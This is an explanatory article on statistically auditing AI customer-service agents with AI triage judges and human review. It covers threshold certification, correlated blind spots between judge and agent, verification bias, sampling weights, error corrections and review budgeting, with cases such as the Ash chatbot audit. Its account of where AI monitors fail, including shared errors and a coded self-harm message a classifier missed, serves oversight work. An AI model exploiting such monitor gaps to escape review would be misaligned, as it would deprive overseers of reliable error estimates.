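The results matched the theory. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85 percent agreement with people, the system decided 63 percent of cases and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78 percent of the time when it judged every case. When Jung and colleagues set GPT-4's threshold without the safety margin, it met the target in only 54 percent of splits. The judges they used are long out of date, but the method for setting the threshold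 works with any judge.

Later versions mostly try to decide more cases under the same kind of guarantee. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) ask the judge to compare two answers in both orders and average the results, which takes two calls instead of the several needed for simulated annotators. With a 10 percent limit on errors, the observed rate was just under the limit. This method suits comparisons between two answers, since a single transcript has no order to swap. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) decides more cases by sending uncertain ones to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining.

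A company with rare failures needs a limit on the failure rate among the conversations that its triage model passes, and that limit has to be far below the base rate. Guaranteeing overall agreement would not be enough, because a model that passed all 100,000 conversations would be right about 99 percent of them and miss every failure. To show with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 0.2 percent of passed conversations contain a serious failure, the company would need about 1,150 labelled conversations that the model had passed, with no serious failures among them. Gan and colleagues set separate limits for work that a judge rejects and work that it passes, and at practical limits they could rarely certify the judge to pass anything.

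### When new cases stop resembling the labelled ones

All these guarantees assume that the new and labelled conversations are drawn at random from the same pool. This assumption often fails in customer service. When the shop changes its returns policy, starts selling furniture or installs a new version of the AI agent, the 500 labelled conversations no longer represent the new ones.

The guarantee can still hold under some changes. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and the method still met its targets more than 90 percent of the time. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small models that choose from a list of options under harsher changes, including new subjects, different proportions of each answer and requests that no option covered. They set a 10 percent limit on errors. With their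 best certified threshold, the error rate exceeded that limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. It did so in 5 to 15 tests when they used the model's highest probability as its confidence, with the same certification.

Saeed and colleagues also found that a simple check, comparing the model's recent mix of answers with its usual mix, detected 95 to 99 percent of the changes in answer proportions that confidence-based detectors missed. The shop's triage model normally flags about 4 percent of conversations. If that rises to 8 percent in a week, the shop should label some new cases before it relies on the old threshold.

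Labelled cases can also be less informative when many of them are related. Gan and colleagues studied AI agents that had each attempted the same tasks several times, so many cases succeeded or failed together. On one set of web tasks, a standard certificate allowed the judge to decide 98 percent of cases. When they redrew the tasks at random, the error rate exceeded the limit 17.5 percent of the time, although the certificate was supposed to keep this to at most 5 percent. Similarly, if 300 of the shop's 500 labelled conversations concern the same delayed delivery, the shop has far fewer than 500 independent cases. To account for this, Gan and colleagues resample whole tasks when calculating the margin, and the shop could do the same with whole incidents.

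### Shared blind spots

Suppose the shop's returns policy states on its first page that customers pay return postage, but makes an exception for damaged goods three pages later. An AI agent that overlooks the exception will wrongly tell a customer with damaged goods to pay the postage. If the triage model is built on the same underlying model, it may well overlook the exception too and score the conversation as safe.

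*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the risk that a model judging clinical text will give high marks to errors its own model family fails to recognise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. When one model's answers served as the answer key, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked the errors they shared as correct.

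Using a triage model from a different company than the AI agent's only partly avoids shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. Zhang and colleagues found 159 questions on which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. However, *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that repeated errors often differ between models, and that adding evidence from a second model's internal states made them much easier to detect. A triage model from another family is therefore worth having, but its agreement with the AI agent isn't independent confirmation.

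Triage probably improves more when the model has information that the AI agent lacked or ignored, such as the order record, the exact policy clause and what the customer did next. At Keeta, an outside model inspects conversations alongside the tool results, order state and applicable policy. Jiang and colleagues also hide existing quality scores from it so that it can't copy an earlier verdict.

### Confident errors

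Shared blind spots do the most damage when a company uses confidence-based routing, which sends reviewers only the conversations its triage model is unsure about. If the model is 97 percent sure that a conversation contains a failure, this routing accepts the verdict without review, whereas ranking by risk puts the conversation at the top of a reviewer's queue. Under both methods, a conversation that the model wrongly rates as safe with 97 percent confidence never reaches a reviewer.

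A second AI judge often doesn't catch these errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the 84 most confident errors made by a fast classifier called Jev on graded questions with three language models' judgments of the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. Human raters disagreed on most of the items that several people had rated, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Even so, passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model mainly saved money, and was at best 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

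Moving the threshold doesn't help much either. When Zhang and colleagues raised the required consistency from 0.5 to a perfect 1.0, the share of all answers that were wrong but still met the threshold fell only from 7.2 to 5.1 percent. Of the shop's 100 missed failures, a lower flagging threshold would catch those that scored just below the current one, but not those the triage model scored near zero.

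The problem can also grow over time if the shop retrains its triage model only on verdicts from conversations the model flagged, because the training data then leaves out the failures it confidently missed. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues divide their limited capacity for close inspection among the highest-scoring conversations, borderline cases, and a sample of low-scoring or unusual ones, so that the system can still find kinds of failure it hasn't learned to detect.

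## Measuring what the triage misses

If reviewers at the shop read all 3,870 conversations that the triage model flagged in a month, they will find the 900 serious failures among them. They still won't know the model's sensitivity, because the flagged conversations don't show how many failures it missed. If it missed 100, sensitivity is 90 percent. If it missed 2,000, sensitivity is 900 out of 2,900, or 31 percent.

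People also have to read some of the conversations the model passed, and what they can conclude about the rest depends on how the company picks that sample.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. A screening test usually leads to a biopsy only if it finds something, so doctors rarely learn which patients with normal results were ill. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

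Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 percent. But only 40 people with normal scans, a tenth of that group, had a biopsy, so the five cancers found among them suggest about 50 in the whole group. The same scaling gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57 percent.

This correction works only if the 40 people were typical of everyone with a normal scan. If their doctors ordered biopsies because of worrying symptoms, the true number of missed cancers is probably below 50. A company that learns about missed failures from complaints has a similar problem, because customers who complain aren't typical of everyone whose conversation wasn't flagged.

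### Quotas drawn through filters

Contact-centre software makes it easy to draw a sample that looks representative but isn't. In Google Cloud, a manager can set a sampling rule that sends reviewers 500 low-scoring conversations every 30 days. If 60 of them contain a serious failure, the failure rate among low-scoring conversations is about 12 percent, but the AI agent's overall failure rate could be almost anything below that. Filtering by satisfaction score leaves out customers who never gave one, and filtering for handovers leaves out conversations the AI agent finished by itself, like the one about the kettle.

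According to Google's developer reference, leaving the filter empty makes the rule apply to all conversations, which is the right starting point for a random sample. Other settings can still distort the sample. The manager can request a number of conversations overall or from each agent. If the shop runs one AI agent that handles 95,000 routine enquiries and another that handles 5,000 complaints, taking 250 conversations from each makes complaints half of the sample, although they are 5 percent of all conversations.

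The sampling schedule can also skew the sample. In Google Cloud's example, a rule that starts on April 7 and repeats every seven days selects conversations from April 7, then from April 14. Taken literally, the whole sample comes from one day of the week and would miss any fault that appears only on other days. Running the rule every 24 hours avoids this, but the manager should ask for a percentage of conversations, because a fixed number per day would give quiet days too much influence. The company should also confirm that the software picks at random among the eligible conversations and doesn't, for example, take the most recent ones.

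Filtered quotas are still a good way to find failures, but it is a mistake to mix their results with those of a random sample, because the two can differ a lot. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports an example from AI testing. Under one type of prompt, an AI judge's precision was 67 percent on 81 hard cases and 96 percent (23 of 24) in a representative sample. The samples were small, so chance may explain part of the gap, but both figures could be correct for the cases they describe.

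### What a clean sample proves

If the shop draws 600 conversations at random from the 96,130 that the triage model passed, and reviewers find no serious failures in them, the rest could still contain more than a few. The rule of three, a short calculation, gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a result.

Call the share of unflagged conversations that contain a failure p. The chance that one randomly chosen conversation is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that all n conversations in the sample are sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5 percent of the time:

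(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might think it never happens. The paper gives the formula for samples larger than 30.

With 600 clean conversations, the upper bound is 3/600, or 0.5 percent, which would be about 480 missed failures in 96,130 conversations. If the triage model caught 900 failures and missed 480, its sensitivity would be only 65 percent.

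The model in the example missed 100 failures. A random sample of 600 unflagged conversations would contain none of them about 54 percent of the time. If the model had missed 300, the sample would still contain none about 15 percent of the time.

To bring the upper bound down to 100 missed failures, the shop would need to read about 2,900 conversations and find no failures, which would take 145 hours at three minutes each. But if the model really misses 100, a sample of that size will contain about three of them, so the shop will probably find at least one. If it finds three, the best estimate is 100 missed failures and the upper bound is about 260.

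The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise a failure when they read one and that the conversations in the sample are unrelated. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) includes a small check for cases that automatic detectors had missed. Four of the 29 conversations checked (13.8 percent) contained mistreatment, with a 95 percent interval from 5.5 to 30.6 percent. The paper describes even this wide interval as only nominal, because the conversations came in clusters.

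People also confuse the failure rate among unflagged conversations with the share of failures that the model missed. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a language model searched for posts in which AI agents disclosed details about their owners. People then read 361 posts the model had not flagged and found six disclosures, or 1.7 percent. The paper calls this a false negative rate, but that term normally means the share of all disclosures that the model missed, which is 100 percent minus its sensitivity. The 1.7 percent is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. In the shop's case, 0.1 percent of unflagged conversations contain a failure, but the model misses 10 percent of failures. A manager who reported the first number as the second would understate the share of missed failures by a factor of about 100.

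### The Ash audit

One company, Slingshot AI in the US, has published an audit of real conversations that includes a random sample. When a user seems at risk of suicide or self-harm, its mental-health chatbot, Ash, is supposed to suggest a crisis line. A separate safety classifier monitors what the user writes and can show a banner with crisis resources. The audit, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), counted a conversation as a failure if the user was at risk but got neither the suggestion nor the banner.

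An AI judge ran four times on each of 20,000 randomly drawn conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. If the judge flagged a conversation that the safety classifier had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged conversations | 576 | 224 |
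| Already detected by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as at risk | 45 | 35 |
| At risk and given no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The threshold changed because the September rule sent the clinicians more false alarms than they could keep reading. There is some evidence that the change was safe. The judge had flagged all three failures in at least three of its four runs, and none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags was a failure.

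All three failures involved self-harm, not suicide. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact a person but gave no hotline until two conversations later. In the third, a user wanted to self-harm, and Ash calmed them but did not mention crisis resources. The user had received those resources a week earlier and received them again three days after the conversation.

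Stamatis and colleagues divide the three failures by all 800 flagged conversations and report a rate of 0.38 percent. That rate is a poor guide to how often Ash fails someone at risk, because clinicians found no risk in 264 of those conversations and the safety classifier had already detected the risk in another 456. Ash failed in 3.8 percent of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed.

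None of these figures covers conversations that the judge didn't flag. To learn about those, Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 conversations at random from the full 20,000 and gave them to clinicians who couldn't see what the judge or the classifier had decided. The clinicians found a user at risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five conversations in which the clinicians found no risk.

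Zero failures in 600 conversations puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.5 percent of all conversations, by the rule of three. But users were at risk in only 1 percent of the sample. If that share is typical, a 0.5 percent failure rate would mean that Ash failed about half of the people at risk.

It is more informative to look only at the six conversations in which Ash could have failed. The approximation 3/n doesn't work for such a small number, so the exact equation is needed:

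(1 − p)^6 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

Ash succeeded in all six conversations with at-risk users, so the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate with these users is about 39 percent. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would require about 60 at-risk conversations without a failure, and clinicians would need to read around 6,000 random conversations to find that many.

The same six conversations are the only direct evidence of the judge's sensitivity. The paper reports 100 percent, with a 95 percent interval that goes down to 54 percent. It then divides the three known failures by 54 percent and concludes that there may have been about 5.5 failures among all 20,000 conversations. This assumes that the judge is as likely to flag a conversation in which Ash failed as one in which Ash responded well, which is doubtful.

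Language that confuses one AI system may confuse another. One user had set up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code, though Ash understood them. If both Ash and the judge had missed such a code, only the random sample could have revealed the failure. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of 600 may be too small to detect rare kinds of failure.

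Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. The conversations came only from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and those users may differ from the rest. Still, the authors hid the AI verdicts from the clinicians and published three failures of their own product. Random sampling is the right design, but the sample was too small to show that Ash reliably helps people at risk.

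### Reading more of the risky conversations

Reading 6,000 random conversations to find 60 relevant ones is slow. A company can sample risky conversations more often than others and still estimate the overall failure rate if it knows each conversation's chance of selection. It weights each result by one divided by that chance, which is called inverse-probability weighting. For example, a conversation with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten conversations.

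Here is how this works if the shop's reviewers read a random 10 percent of flagged conversations and a random 1 percent of the others:

| | Conversations | Read | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,870 | 387 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 96,130 | 961 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,348 | 91 | | 1,000 |

The raw failure rate is 91 out of 1,348, or 6.8 percent, which far overestimates the overall rate because reviewers read so many flagged conversations. The weighted estimate is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1.0 percent.

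A simple random sample of 1,348 conversations would contain only about 13 failures, and its estimate of the monthly total would typically be off by about 270. The weighted estimate takes the same amount of reading and is typically off by about 130.

The estimate of sensitivity is much less reliable. The single failure found among the unflagged conversations accounts for a tenth of the estimated total, and finding exactly one was partly luck. If the triage model misses 100 failures and people read 1 percent of the unflagged conversations, they will find no failures 37 percent of the time, one 37 percent of the time, and two or more 26 percent of the time. The estimated sensitivity would be 100 percent with none, 90 percent with one, and 82 percent with two.

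The estimate in the cancer example is just as fragile. When Cronin and Vickers reduced the number of missed cancers found by biopsy from two to one, the corrected sensitivity rose from 77 to 87 percent. They also examined a published study of a cervical-cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent. The study had found no missed cases, and they calculate that a single one would have reduced the figure to 70 percent. They conclude that standard corrections are inadequate when there are few known misses. The shop can collect more known misses by pooling several months of results, as long as neither the AI agent nor the triage model has changed much over that period.

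Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a more flexible version of this method to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that the system gives every item its own chance of selection, instead of using one rate for flagged items and another for the rest. It first calculates a weight for each item:

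w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of times users saw the item that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk affect selection. Pinterest normally sets both to 1, so doubling an item's views doubles its weight, and doubling its risk score very nearly does. The small number ε gives items with a risk score of zero some chance of selection, so the sample can include violations that the safety models scored at zero.

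The chance of drawing an item, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. After the system has labelled the sampled items, it estimates the share of views that went to violating content:

estimated share = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

Y is 1 if the item breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and each sum runs over the sampled items. For the shop, each conversation counts once, so C is 1 and the formula becomes Σ(Y / p) / Σ(1 / p). This gives the same 1.0 percent for the 1,348 conversations in the table.

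In three policy areas, adding risk scores increased the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5 percent broke the rules, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5 to 1.9 percent and narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent.

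Raising γ to 4 backfired. A fifth of the sample now consisted of violations, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The problem was that low-risk items had become so unlikely to enter the sample that the few that did had enormous weights. Pinterest monitors this with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would be as informative:

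effective sample size = (Σa)² / Σa², where a = C / p

For the shop's 1,348 conversations, it is about 1,040. In the simulation with γ = 4, the effective sample size was about 1 percent of the actual sample size.

Weighting is useful to a company that doesn't fully trust its triage model, because a worse model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't systematically push it up or down. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3 percent of the true value on average, and the confidence interval became up to 63 percent wider. Confident errors are still a problem, because a failure that the model scored near zero will have one of the largest weights in the sample. When Pinterest's figures rise suddenly, experts check the violations with the most influence before the company treats the rise as real.

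The paper comes from Pinterest, which keeps the actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can check the method with the simulation but can't check the published improvements in production.

### Correcting the flag rate

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, and people check a random subset. This lets Pinterest label far more items than people could, but it brings back AI errors. Weighting corrects for how Pinterest chose the items, but not for wrong labels.

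The shop would face the same problem if it simply reported the share of conversations that its triage model flagged. That share is 3.87 percent, almost four times the true failure rate. It consists of the failures the model catches plus the sound conversations it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0090 + 0.0297 = 0.0387

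If the company knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can solve this equation for the base rate. The result is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 0.01

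Correcting for the AI's two error rates turns a flag rate of 3.87 percent into a failure rate of 1.0 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for results from AI judges, along with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in those error rates.

Most flags are false positives because sound conversations far outnumber failures. If the triage model's sensitivity dropped from 90 to 80 percent, the flag rate would fall only from 3.87 to 3.77 percent. If its specificity dropped by one point, from 97 to 96 percent, the flag rate would rise to 4.86 percent. Dobi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule and the AI wrongly labels 0.1 percent of acceptable content as violating. About half of the violations it reports are then false.

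Correcting for a model's errors can change published figures substantially. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8 percent of UK police incident logs. After people reviewed many of the labels and the researchers corrected for the errors, the estimate fell to 5.0 percent. Some of the model's mistakes were obvious, such as treating a hotel stay as a sign of homelessness. According to the paper, this kind of correction works only for totals. Similarly, the shop could learn that it had about 1,000 failures without learning which customers to repay.

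Because false positives matter so much, a small error in specificity can ruin the correction. If the shop assumed its triage model's specificity was 97.5 percent when it was really 97, the formula would give a failure rate of 1.6 percent instead of 1.0. Assuming 96.5 percent would give 0.4 percent, and assuming 96 would give a negative rate. By contrast, assuming a sensitivity of 80 percent instead of 90 would raise the estimate only from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. Measuring specificity to within half a point takes about 4,500 sound conversations, and people have to confirm that each one is sound.

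Measuring these error rates once and reusing them every month would save work, but it is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why. The paper examines the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen fraction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. When an AI judge marked biology answers from two models, this number was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

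In one of Fiedler's simulations, a correction with shared error rates was less accurate than no correction. When the shop compares a new version of its AI agent with the old one to see which makes fewer mistakes, it should therefore measure the triage model's error rates separately for each version before relying on corrected figures for either.

### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones

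Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to correct for errors in AI labels. People label a random sample of conversations, and the company subtracts the failure rate based on their labels from the rate based on the AI's labels for the same sample. It then subtracts this difference from the failure rate based on the AI's labels for all conversations. The method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

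Suppose reviewers read 2,000 random conversations from the month and find 16 serious failures, or 0.8 percent. The triage model flagged 68 of those conversations, or 3.4 percent, so its rate was 2.6 points too high. Subtracting 2.6 points from the overall flag rate of 3.87 percent gives an estimated failure rate of about 1.3 percent.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this method is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. They also study a tuned version, called PPI++, which starts from the human result and moves it only part of the way towards what the AI verdicts suggest:

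estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (overall flag rate − flag rate in the sample)

The multiplier λ depends on how informative a flag is. For the shop's triage model it should be about 0.23, nearly the same as the model's precision. The estimate is then 0.8 + 0.23 × (3.87 − 3.4), or about 0.9 percent. The formula adjusts the estimate upward because the sample happened to contain fewer flagged conversations than usual, and so probably slightly fewer failures too.

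On real data, the tuned version, PPI++, gave narrower confidence intervals than the alternatives. Chen and colleagues used between 414 and 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of chatbots, treated a random 10 percent as labelled by people, and estimated how often people preferred one chatbot to the other. The 90 percent confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 points with the plain version, and 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen. An interval 96 points wide rules out almost nothing, since the answer has to lie between 0 and 100 percent.

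But people's preferences in that test were split roughly evenly, and the simulations in the paper cover rates from 10 to 90 percent. Serious failures in customer service are much rarer. Applying the paper's variance formulas to the shop, with a true failure rate of 1 percent and 2,000 random conversations read by people, gives these typical errors:

| Method | Typical error (one standard error) |
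|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 0.22 percentage points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.44 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.39 |
| PPI++ | 0.20 |

At this failure rate, two of the three corrections give worse estimates than the reviewers' verdicts alone. The triage model's verdicts differ from the reviewers' on roughly 3 percent of conversations, three times as many as contain a failure, so estimating its error adds more uncertainty than the extra AI verdicts remove. If a company already has a good random sample of human verdicts for the month, a more sophisticated method may not improve on it. Rogan-Gladen makes more sense when the company has reliable error rates from elsewhere and too few current human verdicts, though Fiedler's warning about reusing error rates then applies.

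PPI++ improves slightly on human verdicts alone, by about as much as reading 25 percent more conversations would. With simple yes-or-no flags, it amounts to estimating the failure rate separately for flagged and unflagged conversations and weighting each by its share of the month's total, much like the weighted sample of 1,348. It helps more as the triage model improves. If the model's specificity rose from 97 to 99.5 percent, PPI++ would make 2,000 human verdicts about as informative as 4,700. It still wouldn't make the estimate of missed failures any more certain, because that depends on how many unflagged conversations people read.

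## Deciding how many conversations people review

The number of conversations reviewers read affects both how many failures a company corrects and how well it can estimate the number it missed. Suppose a reviewer at the shop needs eight minutes for each flagged conversation, to check the transcript, the policy and the order record. Reviewing the 3,870 conversations that the triage model flags in a month would then take 516 hours, or a little over three full-time reviewers. Reading all 100,000 at that rate would take about 13,300 hours, or more than 80 reviewers.

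The shop's threshold for a flag determines where it falls between those two figures. A lower threshold catches more failures but takes more hours of review, so the shop has to decide how many extra hours it will spend to avoid missing a failure.

### The price of one more review

A review pays for itself if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

p × L × r > c

Here p is the probability that the conversation contains a serious failure, L is the loss if nobody corrects it, r is the share of that loss that a review prevents on average, and c is the cost of the review. The share r is below 1 because reviewers miss some failures and an audit comes too late to undo some of the harm.

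If a reviewer costs the shop 30 dollars an hour, eight minutes cost 4 dollars. Suppose also that r is 0.5. The probability at which a review breaks even is c / (L × r), which varies enormously with the loss:

| Loss if nobody corrects the failure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 20 dollars | 40 percent |
| 200 dollars | 4 percent |
| 5,000 dollars | 0.16 percent |

With a single probability threshold for every conversation, reviewers would therefore waste time on small losses and miss large ones. The shop could set a separate threshold for each severity level in its standard. If a faulty instruction may have misled many customers, L should include all their losses.

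Managers often judge a threshold by its average cost per failure found, which can be very misleading. The shop pays about 17 dollars for each of the 900 failures among its current flags. If a lower threshold added 2,000 flags containing 40 more failures, the average would rise only to about 25 dollars. But the extra reviews would cost 8,000 dollars, or 200 dollars for each additional failure found. Reading everything the model doesn't flag would cost about 3,800 dollars per failure.

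The shop also needs to set aside separate hours for its random sample. Reading 961 unflagged conversations, as in the weighted sample, takes another 128 hours a month. If reviewers read the sample only in the time left after the flagged conversations, the shop will have no estimate of missed failures in a busy month. Cutting the reading time to four minutes per conversation would in theory halve all these hours, but reviewers who hurry may miss more failures.

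### READY: the least review that meets a target

Some losses are hard to price, such as the harm from missing a sign that a customer is in danger. A company can instead set a target for how often the AI agent and its reviewers together must get a case right, then look for the cheapest way to meet it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for this in *READY or Not* (READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Most of them work at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company.

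The researchers tried this approach on audits of hospital records. An AI agent received a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gave its level of confidence.

The first step is to test the agent on cases with known answers. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 AI systems on 750 such cases and recorded each system's answers and confidence. A person would step in only after a system had finished, so the researchers could try any confidence threshold on the saved results without rerunning the systems.

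Next comes the search for a review policy. For each threshold, the researchers used half of the cases to estimate how often the combined system would be right:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of human review

They chose the threshold that needed the least review while beating the target by five percentage points. The margin matters because, when many thresholds are compared, the one needing the least review often meets the target partly by chance on the cases used to choose it. Across all the targets they tried, 95 percent of the policies chosen with the margin passed the final test, compared with 46 percent of those chosen without it.

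They then froze the threshold and tested it on the other 375 cases. A system passed only if the lower bound of the confidence interval for its reliability exceeded the target. One system, GLM-5.2, scored 76.2 percent against a target of 76 but failed because its lower bound was 72.5. A company in that position needs to test an adjusted threshold on new cases.

Under this procedure, two systems with nearly the same accuracy needed different amounts of human review. Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of the first 375 cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To qualify at the 76 percent target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of cases, compared with 29.6 percent for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

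Both systems ended up well above the target, with estimated reliabilities of 82.8 and 85.6 percent, so people reviewed more cases than necessary. Part of the excess came from the margin. The systems also gave only a limited number of confidence values, so the threshold could move only in jumps. On the test cases, reaching 80 percent reliability would have required reviewing at least 29.3 percent of cases for GPT-5.4 and 12.0 percent for Sonnet 5. The advantage of better confidence scores was therefore larger than the headline comparison suggests.

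The weaker part of the study is the human review, because nobody actually reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90 percent of them right, then repeated the analysis with other values:

| Assumed accuracy of human review | GPT-5.4: cases reviewed | Claude Sonnet 5: cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 68.8 percent | 41.6 percent |
| 90 percent | 39.2 percent | 29.6 percent |
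| 100 percent | 27.2 percent | 25.6 percent |

If reviewers were perfect, the two systems would need almost the same amount of review. If reviewers were right 80 percent of the time, nine of the 16 systems would have to send every case to a person to meet the target. The main analysis assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on every case they see, although cases that are difficult for an AI agent are probably harder for people too.

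Chatrath and colleagues report that reviewers would have to be 67.7 percent accurate for the frozen Sonnet 5 policy to pass, and 80.5 percent accurate for the frozen GPT-5.4 policy. A company can compare such a figure with its own reviewers' accuracy on a reference set.

The shop's AI agent already handles 99 percent of conversations without a serious failure, so a limit on uncorrected failures would be a better target. The triage model misses 100 failures a month and flags the other 900. If reviewers recognise 90 percent of those 900, they miss 90, which leaves 190 uncorrected. If they recognise only 80 percent, 280 remain. Lowering the threshold can't bring that back down to 190, because reviewers who miss one failure in five would still leave 200 after reading all 100,000 conversations.

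### When flags outrun reviewers

The shop's 3,870 monthly flags come to about 129 a day. If reviewers can read only 120 a day, the backlog grows by nine cases a day. If they always read the oldest case first, they will be nearly a week behind after three months and almost a month behind after a year. This order makes every customer wait longer without increasing the number of cases reviewed.

Even if reviewers could handle 140 cases a day, which leaves a little spare capacity, the shop would need about two and a half months to clear the backlog from one week in which flags doubled.

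Waiting does much more damage in some cases than in others. The shop can pay a missing refund next month, but a customer who got the wrong cancellation date can't use a correction after the real date has passed. Reviewers should consider how much loss they can still prevent and whether they could prevent it later.

Ranking cases by expected harm can put a less urgent case first. Suppose a reviewer has time today for only one of two cases. In the first, there is a 30 percent chance that the AI agent gave a wrong cancellation date, which will cost the customer 200 dollars unless someone corrects it tonight. In the second, there is a 50 percent chance that a 150-dollar refund is missing, but it can wait until tomorrow. The expected losses are 60 and 75 dollars, so the ranking puts the refund first, even though only the cancellation has to be reviewed today.

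*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem in social media, where a harmful post does more damage with every view. In its example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can check one item. An unchecked text post causes 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unchecked video causes 3 units in the first period, then has an equal chance of causing either none or 6 units in each of the next four periods.

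The video has both the higher immediate harm (3 versus 2) and the higher expected total harm (15 versus 10). A reviewer who goes by either figure will always check the new video, although half of these videos would have done no further harm. A better strategy is to wait one period, then check the video if it takes off or a text post if it doesn't. In this example, waiting reduces the average harm per period from 10 to 8.

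For real platforms, Gocmen and colleagues propose ranking posts by the probability that a post breaks the rules, multiplied by the sum of its recent views and a capped prediction of its future views. The cap stops a small chance of enormous popularity from moving a post to the front. Such a post can wait, because reviewers can still catch it if it does become popular.

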